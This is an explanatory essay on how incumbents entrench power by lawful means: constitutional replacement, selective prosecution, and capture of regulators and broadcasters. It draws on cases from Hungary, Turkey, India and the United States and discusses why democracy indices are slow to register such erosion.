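# Lawful Power Grabs and the Limits of Democracy Indices

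## Entrenching power by lawful means

In April 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 53 percent of the vote in Hungary and just over two thirds of the seats in parliament. A two-thirds majority can amend the Hungarian constitution, and Fidesz used its majority to replace the constitution altogether. It also lowered the retirement age for judges, which removed much of the judiciary's senior leadership. After the European Court of Justice ruled that the new age broke EU law, Orbán took the judges back, but into less influential posts, since EU law did not require the government to give them their old ones back. The legal scholar Ozan Varol recounts the affair in *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015). Meanwhile party loyalists took over the public prosecutor's office, the state audit office, the media board and the election commission. Orbán won three more elections and held office until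 2026.

The government defended these measures by pointing out that voters had given it the majority and that the old constitution formally dated from 1949 and the communist takeover. Ministers also argued that judges should retire at the same age as other public servants. Most of the program went through parliament by the prescribed procedure. But together the measures meant the prime minister would be hard for voters to remove and hard for courts and auditors to restrain. Lawful entrenchment is an umbrella term for formally legal acts that make an incumbent harder to remove or restrain.

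### The terms

Scholars have coined several narrower terms, which differ in the kind of law they cover and in whether they require a motive.

In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) defines the term as the use of constitutional change, by amendment or replacement, to make a state significantly less democratic than it was. Such regimes still hold elections, but in Landau's examples of Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela, leaders reworked constitutions to make themselves "difficult to dislodge" and to pack or disable the courts.

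Varol's term "stealth authoritarianism" extends the idea to ordinary law. It is the anti-democratic use of legal mechanisms that also exist in respectable democracies. A government sues a newspaper for libel or charges a rival with tax evasion, where an older dictatorship would have closed the newspaper or jailed the rival without trial. The term describes practices, not a type of regime, so applying it to something that happens in the United States does not imply that the country is an autocracy.

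Kim Lane Scheppele, a scholar of law and politics, uses the term "autocratic legalism" for cases in which a leader wins an election, treats the win as a mandate to override everyone else, and uses lawful reforms to remove the checks on the executive. The reforms need not change the constitution's text. In *Autocratic legalism*, McGee contrasts Hungary with Poland, where the Law and Justice party lacked the seats to amend the constitution after 2015 and passed ordinary laws that weakened the Constitutional Tribunal.

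Executive aggrandizement, a concept from Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), adds that the process is gradual. Elected executives weaken the checks on their power one by one. Each step is lawful, because voters or legislators approve it or because someone who won office in a free election has the legal power to order it. Bermeo contrasts this with the executive coup, in which an elected leader suspends the constitution. Five democracies had executive coups in the 1990s, but only Niger had one between 2000 and 2013.

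One of Bermeo's main examples is the left-wing government of President Rafael Correa in Ecuador. His plan for a constitutional assembly won 82 percent of the vote, and the constitution the assembly wrote won 64 percent. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess. Correa changed the rules for licensing parties, drawing districts and allocating seats, and by 2013 his party held 73 percent of the legislature while its strongest competitor had less than 9 percent. Much of his support came from his redistributive programs, which cut poverty and inequality by more than the country had ever seen.

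Landau and Scheppele include the leader's purpose in their definitions. Bermeo focuses mainly on how a change affects the opposition's ability to challenge the executive. Varol refers to "anti-democratic ends" but concedes that a politician's ends are often unclear, and so defines them by a result, the erosion of partisan alternation (the cycling of power among more than one party). Defining ends by a result helps because outsiders can observe results but can mostly only guess at motives.

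### Why an incumbent would choose the law

Varol's explanation assumes that politicians weigh benefits against drawbacks and want most of all to stay in office, which he admits is reductive. On these assumptions, open repression is attractive because it is quick and easy. Prison silences a journalist sooner than a libel suit does, and closing a civic group takes less work than subjecting it to repeated inspections. The drawbacks come later, and they have grown since the end of the Cold War.

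Entrenching power by lawful means helps a government avoid penalties and criticism from abroad. A government that openly seizes power may lose aid, trade benefits or its seat in international bodies. The charters of the Organization of American States and the African Union both provide for sanctions after an unconstitutional interruption of democracy, but these clauses rarely apply to lawful changes. Borrowing laws from abroad also makes it awkward for foreign critics to object. Turkey long required a party to win 10 percent of the national vote before it could enter parliament, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the rule. German politicians were badly placed to object, because Germany has a 5 percent threshold, which it adopted to keep its parliament from splintering. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, had itself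 promoted financial surveillance laws like Russia's, and it went on commending Russia's laws despite evidence of abuse.

Visible repression can split a government's own supporters and bring crowds into the street, as it did in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004, and Tunisia and Egypt in 2011. A politician's tax conviction on sound evidence gives people no comparable occasion to protest. Some citizens will conclude that the politician was guilty, and they may be right. Bermeo similarly argues that changes to voter registration or the makeup of an electoral commission are too arcane to rouse many people. *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (Haggard and Kaufman 2021) examines sixteen cases and lists the incremental nature of the abuses among three causes of backsliding, because small steps divide and disorient the opposition.

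Using lawful means also makes abuse harder to detect. Prosecutors and police everywhere have discretion over whom to pursue. Where tax evasion is common, a prosecutor can charge only the government's opponents, and each case may be well founded. To prove abuse, an outsider has to show that the government's allies did the same thing and were not charged, which requires evidence about cases that were never brought.

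The theory predicts this behavior mainly from governments that need votes, foreign approval or foreign investors, and these tend to be in the gray zone between democracy and dictatorship. Monarchies that claim a religious or historical title, and juntas that rely on force, have less to gain from appearances. Elected leaders in established democracies may also be tempted, since their country's reputation gives them cover, but courts, the press and the opposition can expose them.

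Varol illustrates the theory with many cases but does not test it statistically. For the general trend, he relies on ratings from Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries' political rights and civil liberties. It rated 46 percent of countries "not free" in 1972 and 24 percent in 2012. He reads the drop as a sign that open repression had become too damaging to the governments that used it. But he also argues that the usual checklists are bad at detecting lawful repression. If so, part of the drop could come from governments that got better ratings by changing their methods, and the figures cannot distinguish them from governments that became freer.

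### Telling entrenchment from hard politics

The useful test for entrenchment is whether an act makes the incumbent harder to remove, restrain or criticize. Most government actions that opponents hate do not pass this test. A tax cut or an abortion law may enrage half the country without changing the opposition's chances at the next election, whereas giving the ruling party control of the election commission reduces them. Criticism belongs in the test because voters who hear nothing against a government have little reason to replace it.

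Bermeo gives several reasons why the test, though easy to state, is hard to apply to any single act. Established democracies routinely change their laws on elections, media and associations. Proving a bad purpose is difficult. The institutions under attack are also sometimes bad themselves. A court may shield corrupt politicians, for example, or a media baron may use a channel to attack personal opponents. Fierce media criticism, street protest and the decisions of legislators and judges had driven each of Correa's three elected predecessors from office early. Some of what he did to those institutions was self-protection, and a fair-minded Ecuadorian might have thought it overdue.

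The effect of a legal change also depends on the institutions around it. Lowering the retirement age for judges does little harm if an independent body chooses their successors, but a great deal if the ruling party does. Scheppele calls a regime assembled from parts that work well enough elsewhere a "Frankenstate". In *Judicial Reform or Abusive Constitutionalism in Israel* (2023), Rosalind Dixon, David Landau and Yaniv Roznai argue that one must judge a change in judicial power by its cumulative practical effect on the whole system of checks. They call the Israeli changes "abusive" or "proto-abusive", using the second term for steps that would do damage only in combination with later ones. Supporters of the reform answer that the Supreme Court had itself gathered powers that voters never gave it.

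Waiting for results is safer but slow. Varol treats several electoral cycles without a change of party, together with widespread use of these practices, as a strong sign that a country is becoming less democratic. His example is the American South for much of the twentieth century. Neither sign is enough alone. A party can win repeatedly because people like it, and Iran, which is not a democracy, has had fairly frequent and unpredictable turnover.

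Hungary is now a harder case than any of these. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party beat Fidesz with 55.3 percent of the vote and 141 seats, according to *Breaking the Spell* (2026), an advocacy group's review of the new government's first hundred days. Those seats are 71 percent of the chamber, a constitutional majority like the one Orbán had in 2010. On July 13 parliament voted 139 to 6 for an amendment to remove President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally, while Fidesz boycotted the session. The amendment's stated purpose was "restoring rule-of-law democracy", according to *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (Spike, 2026). It also requires Constitutional Court judges to retire at 70, which affects Orbán's allies, and limits lawmakers to twelve years, according to The Straits Times' *Hungary's Orban-allied president signs law change ending his term in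 office* (2026). In *Ungarn* (2026), the Austrian journalist Jonas Heitzer summed up the hundred days as Magyar beating Orbán's system with its own weapons.

Read strictly, the test goes against Magyar on the president and the judges, since both could have restrained him. The term limit is more ambiguous because it also binds Tisza, though it will affect Fidesz's veterans first if past years count. The defense is that Orbán put his people in these offices to outlast an election defeat, so leaving them there would preserve the old entrenchment. Dixon and Landau (2022) observe in *Healing Liberal Democracies* that democracies erode and recover through the same formal mechanisms, so the procedure alone cannot show which is happening. Tisza's next steps will be better evidence. It has promised a new constitution after a year to eighteen months of drafting, followed by a referendum. It has yet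 to show whether it will give up electoral rules that turn 55 percent of the vote into 71 percent of the seats, the kind of advantage successors often keep.

Cases like this feed the objection that people apply the label to governments they dislike, and scholars of the subject have raised it too. Levinson (2021), in *Assessing "Abusive Constitutionalism" in a Complex Political Universe*, remarked that "illiberal constitutionalism" is hard to define exactly and that one is tempted to fall back on "we know it when we see it", an American judge's famous line about pornography. Tushnet (2021), reviewing the same work by Dixon and Landau, found some of their arguments mistaken or overstated, though productively so. Dixon and Landau narrow the term by counting a change as abusive only if it undermines a "minimum core" of democracy, which consists of free and fair multiparty elections, political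 rights and freedoms, and basic institutional checks. This rules out many partisan complaints, but people can still disagree about which checks are basic. The objection is strong when someone applies the label to a single law in the week it passes, but much weaker when the judgment covers a long series of acts that all favor the same incumbent and the critic would say the same with the parties reversed.

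### Democracy indices

Most outsiders do not follow every country's laws and rely on summaries such as democracy indices. These give each country a numerical rating of how democratic it is, usually every year and usually based at least partly on expert judgment. The best known come from Freedom House; the Polity project, which rates countries from -10 to +10; and Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a University of Gothenburg project that surveys specialists on each country. Political scientists use the scores to study why democracies fail, and forecasters use them to estimate which will fail next. Governments use similar ratings to decide who gets aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, chooses recipients partly by indicators of political rights, civil liberties and the rule of law.

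A democracy index can help only if lawful entrenchment changes its score, and the early record is mixed. Varol pointed out that in data running to 2013, three years into Hungary's entrenchment program, Polity gave Hungary a perfect 10 and Turkey a 9. By 2021, V-Dem's annual report ranked Poland as the country moving fastest toward autocracy, with Hungary second. McGee cites that ranking but argues that checklists tend to miss this kind of decline because courts still sit and elections still take place. The ranking and McGee's argument can both be right if scores do change, but late.

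Artificial intelligence could widen the gap. Varol notes that leaders rely on police officers and prosecutors to make arrests and file charges, so selective use of the law works only if the regime can get these subordinates to target the people it chooses, by promoting, reassigning or firing them. Country experts notice such purges because officials resign or talk to reporters. If software chose which tax returns to audit or which permits to delay, a leader who controlled it might need fewer loyal officials and fewer dismissals, and every decision could still be lawful on its face. The indicators that forecasters use to predict autocratization might then move only after the incumbent had become very hard to remove, or not at all.

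## Selective prosecution and enforcement

Selective enforcement means applying a valid law to opponents but not to allies who broke it in the same way. Varol opens his article with a saying he credits to Óscar Benavides, a former president of Peru: "For my friends, everything. For my enemies, the law." Even if every case that reaches court is sound, prosecutors abuse their power by not bringing similar cases against allies.

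### How the mechanism works

Selective prosecution depends on a law that many people break, or one so vague that almost anyone might have broken it. Tax, procurement and campaign finance rules are detailed enough that a determined investigator will often find a breach. Turkey also has vaguer laws against insulting the president and, since 2022, spreading disinformation. Lee (2026) writes in *The Stealthy Decay* that thousands of people have faced charges under the insult law and that enforcement seems to fall mostly on the government's critics, but gives no figures for government supporters who said similar things.

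Selective prosecution also requires knowing who broke the law. Varol quotes a KGB veteran who ran Russia's financial intelligence unit and described its job as "to know everything about everybody." Software that searches official records for offenses could make finding offenders much easier.

Prosecutors then have to choose which cases to pursue, normally based on how serious the offense is, how strong the evidence is and how much money their office has. A decision not to prosecute usually needs no public explanation, and courts rarely review it.

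To use that discretion against opponents, a leader needs influence over the people who exercise it. *Assessing the Trump DOJ's investigations and prosecutions*, an analysis by the advocacy group Protect Democracy, reports that the U.S. Justice Department has gutted its Public Integrity Section and ended the section's role in vetting criminal investigations of politicians. In July 2025 President Donald Trump's administration fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor in New York whose father, former FBI director James Comey, is a longtime adversary of Trump. A judge ruled the firing illegal (Carter 2026, *Judge rules Maurene Comey's firing by Trump admin was illegal*), but the ruling came fifteen months after she had lost her cases. A leader who also controls the courts can prosecute opponents with weaker evidence.

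The obvious targets are people who can win votes, pay for an opposition or publish criticism. The Russian oil executive Mikhail Khodorkovsky funded opposition parties and critical media, and in April 2003 he confirmed that he would enter politics himself. Within months prosecutors charged him with tax evasion and fraud, and he spent ten years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated his rights in how it detained him, but it did not find enough evidence that the prosecution was politically motivated. The ruling suggests that few defendants will be able to prove political motivation to the court's standard.

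Investigations and penalties can damage a company whatever the final ruling. In 2009 the Turkish tax authorities fined the Doğan Media Group, the country's largest media company, $2.5 billion. A few months earlier Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister and now president, had asked the public to boycott its newspapers. The fine was eventually reduced to about $600 million, but Doğan still had to sell two of Turkey's largest newspapers and its main television station. In 2013 a hotel belonging to the Koç Group, Turkey's largest company, sheltered protesters from tear gas. Weeks later finance ministry inspectors raided the group's three main energy companies, in what the ministry called routine audits. Koç lost an estimated $930 million in market value in one day, before the inspectors could have reached any findings.

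Officials can also use libel suits to pressure critics without winning in court. By 1964 officials in the American South had filed suits seeking $388 million from news organizations and civil rights leaders. That year the Supreme Court curbed such suits in *New York Times v. Sullivan*, which required public officials to prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Russia, by contrast, made libel a crime again in 2012, less than a year after decriminalizing it. The Mass Media Defence Centre estimated that journalists were the defendants in about 60 percent of Russian defamation cases.

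In some countries a prosecution can end in a ban from office. Indian law disqualifies a legislator who receives a prison sentence of two years or more. In March 2023 a court in Gujarat sentenced the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi to exactly two years for criminal defamation, over a campaign remark about the surname Modi, and he lost his seat the next day. The Supreme Court suspended the conviction that August and he returned to parliament. The United States has no such rule for the presidency, and Trump won the 2024 election with a felony conviction.

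### Forty-two sound convictions

Suppose 50 officials from the opposition and 50 from the governing camp have broken the same rule on declaring gifts. Prosecutors charge 40 of the opposition's officials and 2 of the government's, a prosecution rate of 80 percent for the opposition and 4 percent for the government. All 42 are guilty, and each is soundly convicted after a fair trial. If prosecutors had chosen 42 of the 100 officials at random, the chance of a split this lopsided would have been less than one in a trillion.

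An appeal judge who read the 42 files would find nothing wrong in any of them. An expert who read them to score the country for a democracy index would also see only lawful convictions, because the 58 officials who were never charged have no files. A government spokesman can even cite the two convictions on the government's side as proof that the law applies to everyone.

The pattern is evidence of abuse only if we know how many officials on each side broke the rule. The opposition accounts for 95 percent of the convictions, but if only two government officials had broken the rule, the same 40 and 2 convictions would mean that prosecutors had charged 80 percent of the opposition's offenders and 100 percent of the government's. Published figures on real countries are nearly always counts of this kind, without the number of offenders.

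### Turkey

Ekrem İmamoğlu has beaten candidates from Erdoğan's party in three elections for mayor of Istanbul. Police arrested him in March 2025, in the same week that the main opposition party voted to make him its presidential candidate. The day before the arrest, Istanbul University revoked his degree. The constitution requires presidential candidates to have a university degree.

He has been in jail ever since and faces three trials at once. He denies all the charges. In the largest trial, prosecutors accuse him of corruption, bribery and rigging public tenders, and seek a sentence of between 828 and 2,352 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu begins 4-day defense in corruption trial*. In the second, they accuse him of political espionage and seek 15 to 20 years in prison and a political ban for him, his campaign director, a journalist and a businessman, according to Hürriyet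 Daily News' *İmamoğlu stands trial in espionage e case*. The third concerns the alleged forgery of his diploma, and Hürriyet Daily News' *İmamoğlu faces 3 hearings on same day* (2026) gives December 25 as the next hearing date.

The corruption trial opened on March 9, 2026 with 107 defendants in custody. The court had released about half of them by August, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul court resumes İmamoğlu trial after 40-day recess*. In November it began hearing 60 witnesses and complainants, some of whom testify under code names, so their evidence is hard for outsiders to check. On December 4 the court kept 37 of the 436 defendants in detention, released one and adjourned without a verdict until January 4, 2027, according to Yeni Akit's *‘İmamoğlu suç örgütü’ davası 4 Ocak’a ertelendi* (2026).

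İmamoğlu told the court that the case is part of a two-year campaign against opposition politicians, journalists, trade unions and businesspeople. Since his arrest, the government has said that the courts are independent, and pro-government newspapers such as Daily Sabah cover the trial as a major corruption case. Both accounts could be partly true. Istanbul's city government awards enormous contracts, and it would not be surprising if some were corrupt. Cities run by Erdoğan's party also award large contracts, and the question is whether investigators have examined those as thoroughly. The trial will not settle that, because the judges only have to decide whether these defendants did what the indictment alleges.

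The timing is easier to assess. His arrest and the loss of his degree came within two days of each other, just before his nomination, and either could keep him off the ballot. Even if he wins every case, he will have spent nearly two years in jail.

### India

The Enforcement Directorate, the Indian agency that investigates money laundering, is part of the finance ministry. It therefore answers to the national government, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) has led since 2014. In September 2022 the newspaper Indian Express counted 121 prominent politicians whom the agency had arrested, raided, questioned or booked since 2014, of whom 115 (95 percent) belonged to the opposition. Under the previous government, led by the Congress party, 14 out of 26 (54 percent) did.

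Opposition politicians now give a higher figure. ANI's *Did 196 Raids in Two Years, Convicted Just 2* (2026) reports a September 2026 claim by Priyank Kharge, the Congress home minister of the state of Karnataka, that the agency had carried out 196 raids, 98 percent of them on opposition leaders, and won two convictions. Kharge was defending his own side, but his figures for raids and convictions are close to official ones. In March 2025 the government told parliament that the agency had opened 193 cases against politicians in ten years and secured two convictions, but it did not break the cases down by party.

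The government says the agency works independently and follows the evidence. Modi has also said that only about 3 percent of its cases involve politicians. That figure may well be right, but it doesn't measure selectivity, which depends on how the agency divides its attention among politicians. A better argument is that the agency also pursues BJP members. *Why the ED is going after a BJP leader* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that Vikas Garg, who became convenor of the Delhi BJP's economic cell in 2024, faces money laundering charges over an illegal betting app.

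Nobody knows how many politicians on each side have laundered money, but many are suspected of crimes. A report to the Supreme Court in August 2026 found that 251 of the 543 members of the lower house face criminal cases, and 170 of them face serious ones, according to Press Trust of India's *251 Lok Sabha MPs, 14 Chief Ministers face criminal cases* (2026). The report did not break these figures down by party. A breakdown would be hard to interpret, because state police forces bring most of the cases and answer to whichever party runs the state. Suvendu Adhikari, now the BJP chief minister of West Bengal, has 29 cases against him, and police filed many of them while his rivals governed the state.

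Still, differences in wrongdoing alone are unlikely to explain the Indian Express figures. If the two sides had about the same number of prominent politicians, those in the opposition would have to attract well-founded suspicion at 19 times the rate of those in government. Congress had governed India for most of the time since independence and had more time to accumulate scandals, which could explain some of the gap in the early years but less of it by 2022.

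Few of these cases reach a verdict, so most of the harm comes earlier. The agency arrested Arvind Kejriwal, then chief minister of Delhi and leader of a rival party, weeks before the 2024 general election, and the Supreme Court did not grant him regular bail until that September. The agency can also freeze property long before a trial. In September 2026 the Supreme Court pressed the agency about the adjudication of 3,000 such cases in 180 days and stressed the serious consequences for owners, according to Hindustan Times' *‘3,000 cases in 180 days’* (2026).

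The agency now wants to finish trials in six to eight months and raise its conviction rate, according to *2029 चुनाव से पहले ED का बड़ा एक्शन प्लान* (Rajput, 2026). Faster trials would be fairer to the accused but would not make the choice of targets any fairer. A higher conviction rate would bring India closer to the example of the 42 officials, in which every file is in order.

### The United States

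On September 20, 2025, Trump posted a message to Attorney General Pam Bondi that named James Comey, New York Attorney General Letitia James and Senator Adam Schiff and demanded justice "now". Erik Siebert, the career prosecutor who headed the federal prosecutors' office in eastern Virginia, had just left. Trump replaced him with Lindsey Halligan, one of his personal lawyers, who had never prosecuted a case, according to the International Bar Association's *US presidency*. Within three weeks, Halligan obtained indictments of Comey for allegedly lying to Congress and of James for alleged mortgage fraud.

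A judge dismissed the Comey and James cases on November 24, 2025 because Halligan's appointment was unlawful, so the ruling does not settle whether the prosecutions were selective. The Justice Department appealed, and the hearing on September 15, 2026 was likely to focus on the appointment, according to Goudsward (2026), in *US appeals court to hear DOJ bid to revive cases*. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reported that two of the three appeal judges seemed to agree that the cases could not stand because of the appointment. Comey also faces a newer case over classified information. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge sharply questioned his lawyers about their attempt to have it dismissed, according to Deese (2026), in *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid*.

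The mortgage cases involve a rule that many people break. Borrowers get better terms if they describe a house as their main or second home rather than a rental, and some describe it wrongly. Bill Pulte, Trump's housing finance regulator, sent the Justice Department such allegations about James, Schiff and Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. All three deny wrongdoing. Prosecutors put James's gain at about $19,000 over the life of the loan. After the case against her was dismissed, two grand juries declined to indict her again. The Schiff inquiry appears to have stalled. Trump cited the allegation against Cook as grounds for trying to fire her.

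For comparison, the news organization ProPublica reported in September 2025 that three members of Trump's cabinet had mortgages that named more than one house as a main residence. They also denied wrongdoing, and a borrower can have an innocent reason for doing this. But if mortgage documents justified an inquiry in one set of cases, it is hard to see why they did not in the other.

The Justice Department argues that these people broke the law and that their prominence should not protect them. "No one is above the law," Bondi wrote when the grand jury indicted Comey. Administration officials add that the real abuse was the previous administration's prosecution of Trump. The department also argues that Halligan's appointment was valid. The appeal judges asked its lawyer about an awkward precedent, as Naham (2026) reports in *Appeals court mentions Judge Cannon*. In 2024 Judge Aileen Cannon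 dismissed the case against Trump over classified papers at his Mar-a-Lago home because she found the special prosecutor's appointment unlawful.

Most of the other cases have failed. Protect Democracy's *Tracking retaliatory use of arrests, prosecutions, and investigations by the Trump administration* listed 36 entries at the end of July 2026. A grand jury refused to indict Democratic members of Congress who had made a video telling soldiers they need not obey unlawful orders. A judge quashed subpoenas in the investigation of Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, and prosecutors dropped it. Another judge quashed subpoenas to five Democratic officials in Minnesota and called the use of a grand jury to harass political opponents "blatantly unlawful and unethical". In November a judge threw out charges against two former FBI officials over the bureau's investigations of Hunter Biden,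 the former president's son. *Judge accuses DOJ of 'weaponization,' tosses case against ex-FBI officials* (Lucas, 2026) reports that the judge was "deeply troubled" by the mistakes and haste in the case.

By contrast, John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser and later a prominent critic, pleaded guilty in June 2026 to unlawfully keeping defense information. He had emailed notes containing some of the government's most sensitive secrets to his wife and daughter, and hackers linked to Iran had broken into the account. On December 4 a judge sentenced him to six months in prison, though prosecutors wanted five years, according to ABC News' *Ex-Trump adviser John Bolton sentenced to 6 months over classified docs* (2026). His lawyer accused the administration of exaggerating the offense to punish a critic, but Bolton admitted the conduct, and the judge considered it grave.

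Weak cases are in some ways easier to spot, because quashed subpoenas and grand jury refusals to indict make news. Bolton's conviction is sound. Showing that it was selective would require finding officials friendly to Trump who did much the same thing and whom prosecutors did not charge. Trump's own documents case is the obvious comparison, but an imperfect one, because prosecutors did charge him, though under a different administration, and also accused him of obstructing the government's efforts to recover the documents.

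### Separating selectivity from justice

Unequal prosecution rates do not prove bias. In the earlier example of 100 officials, 40 of the opposition's 50 might have hidden gifts worth as much as a house, while the other 10 forgot to declare a bottle of wine. Of the government's 50, 2 might have hidden large gifts and 48 forgotten the wine. A prosecutor who charged only those who hid large gifts would charge 80 percent of the opposition's officials and 4 percent of the government's, without any favoritism. Prosecuting leaders who commit serious crimes is part of the rule of law, and Protect Democracy itself says that sparing people because of their political status is as wrong as retaliating against them.

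A useful comparison has to match people by what they did. Under American law, a defendant who claims selective prosecution must likewise show that the government treated "similarly situated" people differently. A defendant who claims vindictive prosecution must prove that the charge was retaliation for using a legal right, or show facts that make this realistically likely, after which the government must justify the charge. Both claims are hard to win, as Lawfare, a legal affairs site, explains. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defense lawyers showed that all 24 crack cocaine cases their office had closed in 1991 involved black defendants. The Supreme Court held that this did not entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom prosecutors could have charged and did not. The decision protects prosecutors from speculative claims,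 but it also requires defendants to have evidence of unequal treatment before they can see files that might contain it.

A dispute in the Indian state of Kerala comes closer to a matched comparison. The Communist Party of India (Marxist) says that the mining company CMRL also gave money to politicians of the Congress-led alliance, yet the Enforcement Directorate pursues only the party's own leader, Pinarayi Vijayan, according to Amar Ujala's *सीएमआरएल से लेकर ईडी तक* (2026). If the payments were alike, this would be strong evidence of selective enforcement, since the company and the law are the same in both cases. An investigation would have to establish whether they were alike. Favoring Congress would also be odd, because it is the BJP's main national rival. The communists explain it by alleging a deal between the two parties.

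Bias in choosing whom to investigate matters as much as bias in choosing whom to charge. If tax inspectors visit only the town halls that the opposition runs, they will find offenders only there, and the prosecution rate among known offenders may look fair. Even a careful review of whom an agency targeted can cover only one side. In 2013 the US Treasury's inspector general reported that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had singled out groups applying for tax-exempt status by names such as "Tea Party", and Republicans took this as proof of bias. Four years later the same office reported that the IRS had also searched for left-leaning terms such as "Progressive".

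Instructions to prosecute are better evidence than prosecution rates because they bear directly on motive. Protect Democracy looks for public statements by the president or senior officials against the target before or during an investigation, White House involvement in charging decisions, and the removal of career prosecutors who declined to bring a case. Trump's message to Bondi meets the first criterion, and few leaders leave such plain evidence. Without such a record, the group considers whether the target opposed the administration and whether the timing fits. This evidence is much weaker, because any opposition politician meets the first condition and some election is usually near. Protect Democracy also chose which cases to list, and it has filed a brief for one of the defendants. Its list can show that some cases were abusive, but not what share of comparable offenders were not prosecuted.

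Dropped cases are the other main source of evidence. In April 2024 the Indian Express traced 25 opposition politicians under investigation for corruption who had joined the BJP or its allies since 2014. For 23 of them, the case had been closed (3) or had stalled (20). The comparison is strong because it follows the same people, accused of the same offenses, before and after they changed sides. Some weak cases would have stalled anyway, so a fuller test would compare these politicians with similar ones who stayed in opposition.

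In *Assessing Partisan Bias in Federal Public Corruption Prosecutions* (2009), the political scientist Sanford Gordon measured bias without a list of uncharged offenders. He assumed that a biased prosecutor will bring weaker cases against the other party than against his own. Weaker cases should on average end in lighter sentences, so bias should mean shorter sentences for convicted opponents than for convicted allies. Gordon found this pattern in U.S. federal corruption cases under both Bill Clinton and George W. Bush, though other evidence suggested that the figures overstated the bias under Clinton and understated it under Bush.

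The method needs many cases and judges whose sentences reflect the seriousness of the offense, so it would be of little use where the ruling party controls the courts. It would also miss the gap between 80 and 4 percent in the example, because all 42 officials did the same thing and would presumably get the same sentence. Detecting that kind of abuse requires records of the people whom prosecutors let off. India's Supreme Court took a small step toward such records in August 2026, when it ruled that prosecutors need a High Court's approval before they withdraw a case over illicit election money (Anjum, 2026, *ECI Affidavit Shows Lakhs Of Election Blackmoney Cases, But Low Convictions*).

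## Control of regulators, courts and broadcasters

Unlike prosecutors, who need at least the suspicion of a crime, regulators can hurt people who have broken no law, because many businesses cannot operate without official permission. A television station needs a license, and large companies that want to merge usually need approval. An agency can refuse on grounds as loose as "the public interest", or take a long time to answer.

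### Two kinds of capture

Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally get the regulation they want, such as licensing rules that keep out new competitors. Consumers then pay higher prices.

Like an industry, an incumbent can capture a regulator, and can then turn it against rivals and critics. This harms the opposition and also voters, who hear less criticism of the government. Letting elected politicians overrule an agency's officials helps when an industry has captured the agency, but makes it easier for an incumbent to do so. The two kinds of capture can also combine, when companies give the government friendly coverage in exchange for lenient rules.

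Incumbents who capture regulators, courts or broadcasters tend to start with appointments. A government changes who nominates members, adds seats, or gives its own appointees terms that outlast the next election. If it does not want to wait for vacancies, it needs a way to remove sitting members, such as a lower retirement age or a court ruling that lets the leader fire them. These changes look like routine administration, and a new government often has a good reason for some of them.

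The agency then starts making decisions that hurt critics, such as refusing a license, holding up a merger or fining a station. The state can also move its own advertising to friendly outlets without a regulator. As with selective prosecution, only a comparison with similar cases can show whether the official reason is the real one.

### Hungary's broadcasters and newspapers

In 2010 Fidesz created a five-member Media Council, whose members parliament elects to nine-year terms by a two-thirds majority. Fidesz chose all five members. Orbán also appointed a former Fidesz member of parliament to head the wider media authority for nine years. When her successor resigned in late 2021, a few months before an election that Fidesz might have lost, the government installed a new head whose term would run to 2030.

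The council could fine a large broadcaster up to 200 million forints, then nearly $1 million, but its power over licenses mattered more. In 2020 it refused to renew the license of Klubrádió, a Budapest talk station critical of the government, because the station had been late in filing reports on its programming quotas. Klubrádió went off the air in February 2021 and continued online. The European Commission took Hungary to the European Court of Justice, arguing that the penalty was disproportionate and discriminatory.

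Merger reviews helped change who owned the press. In 2011 the council blocked a merger of two foreign publishers, Ringier and Axel Springer. The publishers got approval in 2014 after agreeing to sell a group of newspapers, which went to an Austrian investor. In October 2016 the investor closed the best known of them, the left-leaning daily Népszabadság, and within weeks sold the publishing company to a firm linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a friend of Orbán from his home village.

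In November 2018 Mészáros and other businesspeople close to the government donated more than 400 media outlets, including all the regional daily newspapers, to the new Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). A deal of that size would normally need a review by the competition authority. A week later the government declared it to be of "national strategic importance", which exempted it under a clause that Fidesz had added to the competition law in 2013. A year earlier, the Media Council had blocked a much smaller deal between the television group RTL and the publisher of the news site 24.hu on the grounds that it would endanger media pluralism. Mérték Media Monitor, a Hungarian research group, estimated soon after the KESMA deal that outlets under the ruling party's influence, including the public broadcaster, took nearly 80 percent of the revenue in the news market.

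State advertising kept many of these outlets in business. Earlier governments, including left-wing ones, had also favored friendly newspapers, so a skewed budget alone doesn't show much. *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (2021), by Ádám Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs, examines what happened when an outlet's relationship with the government suddenly changed. Lajos Simicska, who owned a daily newspaper and a news channel, was a close ally of Orbán until they fell out publicly in February 2015. State advertising in his outlets then collapsed, and they began to report much more on government corruption. His audience had not changed overnight, so the usual commercial reasons for advertising cannot explain the collapse. The study is strong evidence that money and coverage moved together, but it covers the years before KESMA.

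Fidesz politicians argued that the left had dominated the press since the communist period and that the new outlets balanced it. They added that critics still had RTL and several popular news sites. Hungarians could find criticism of Orbán if they looked for it, but the state was funding pro-government outlets while its regulator blocked critical ones from growing. In the 2022 campaign the opposition's candidate for prime minister got five minutes on state television.

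Fidesz lost the 2026 election despite its control of the media. In *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, an interview with Gultasli, Scheppele attributes Magyar's victory partly to two years of campaigning in the countryside, where he sometimes visited six or seven villages in a day. Even as a former Fidesz insider with a corruption scandal to talk about, he needed that much campaigning to reach voters whose local newspaper belonged to KESMA. A media system like Hungary's makes an incumbent harder, but not impossible, to remove.

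### Who can fire an American regulator

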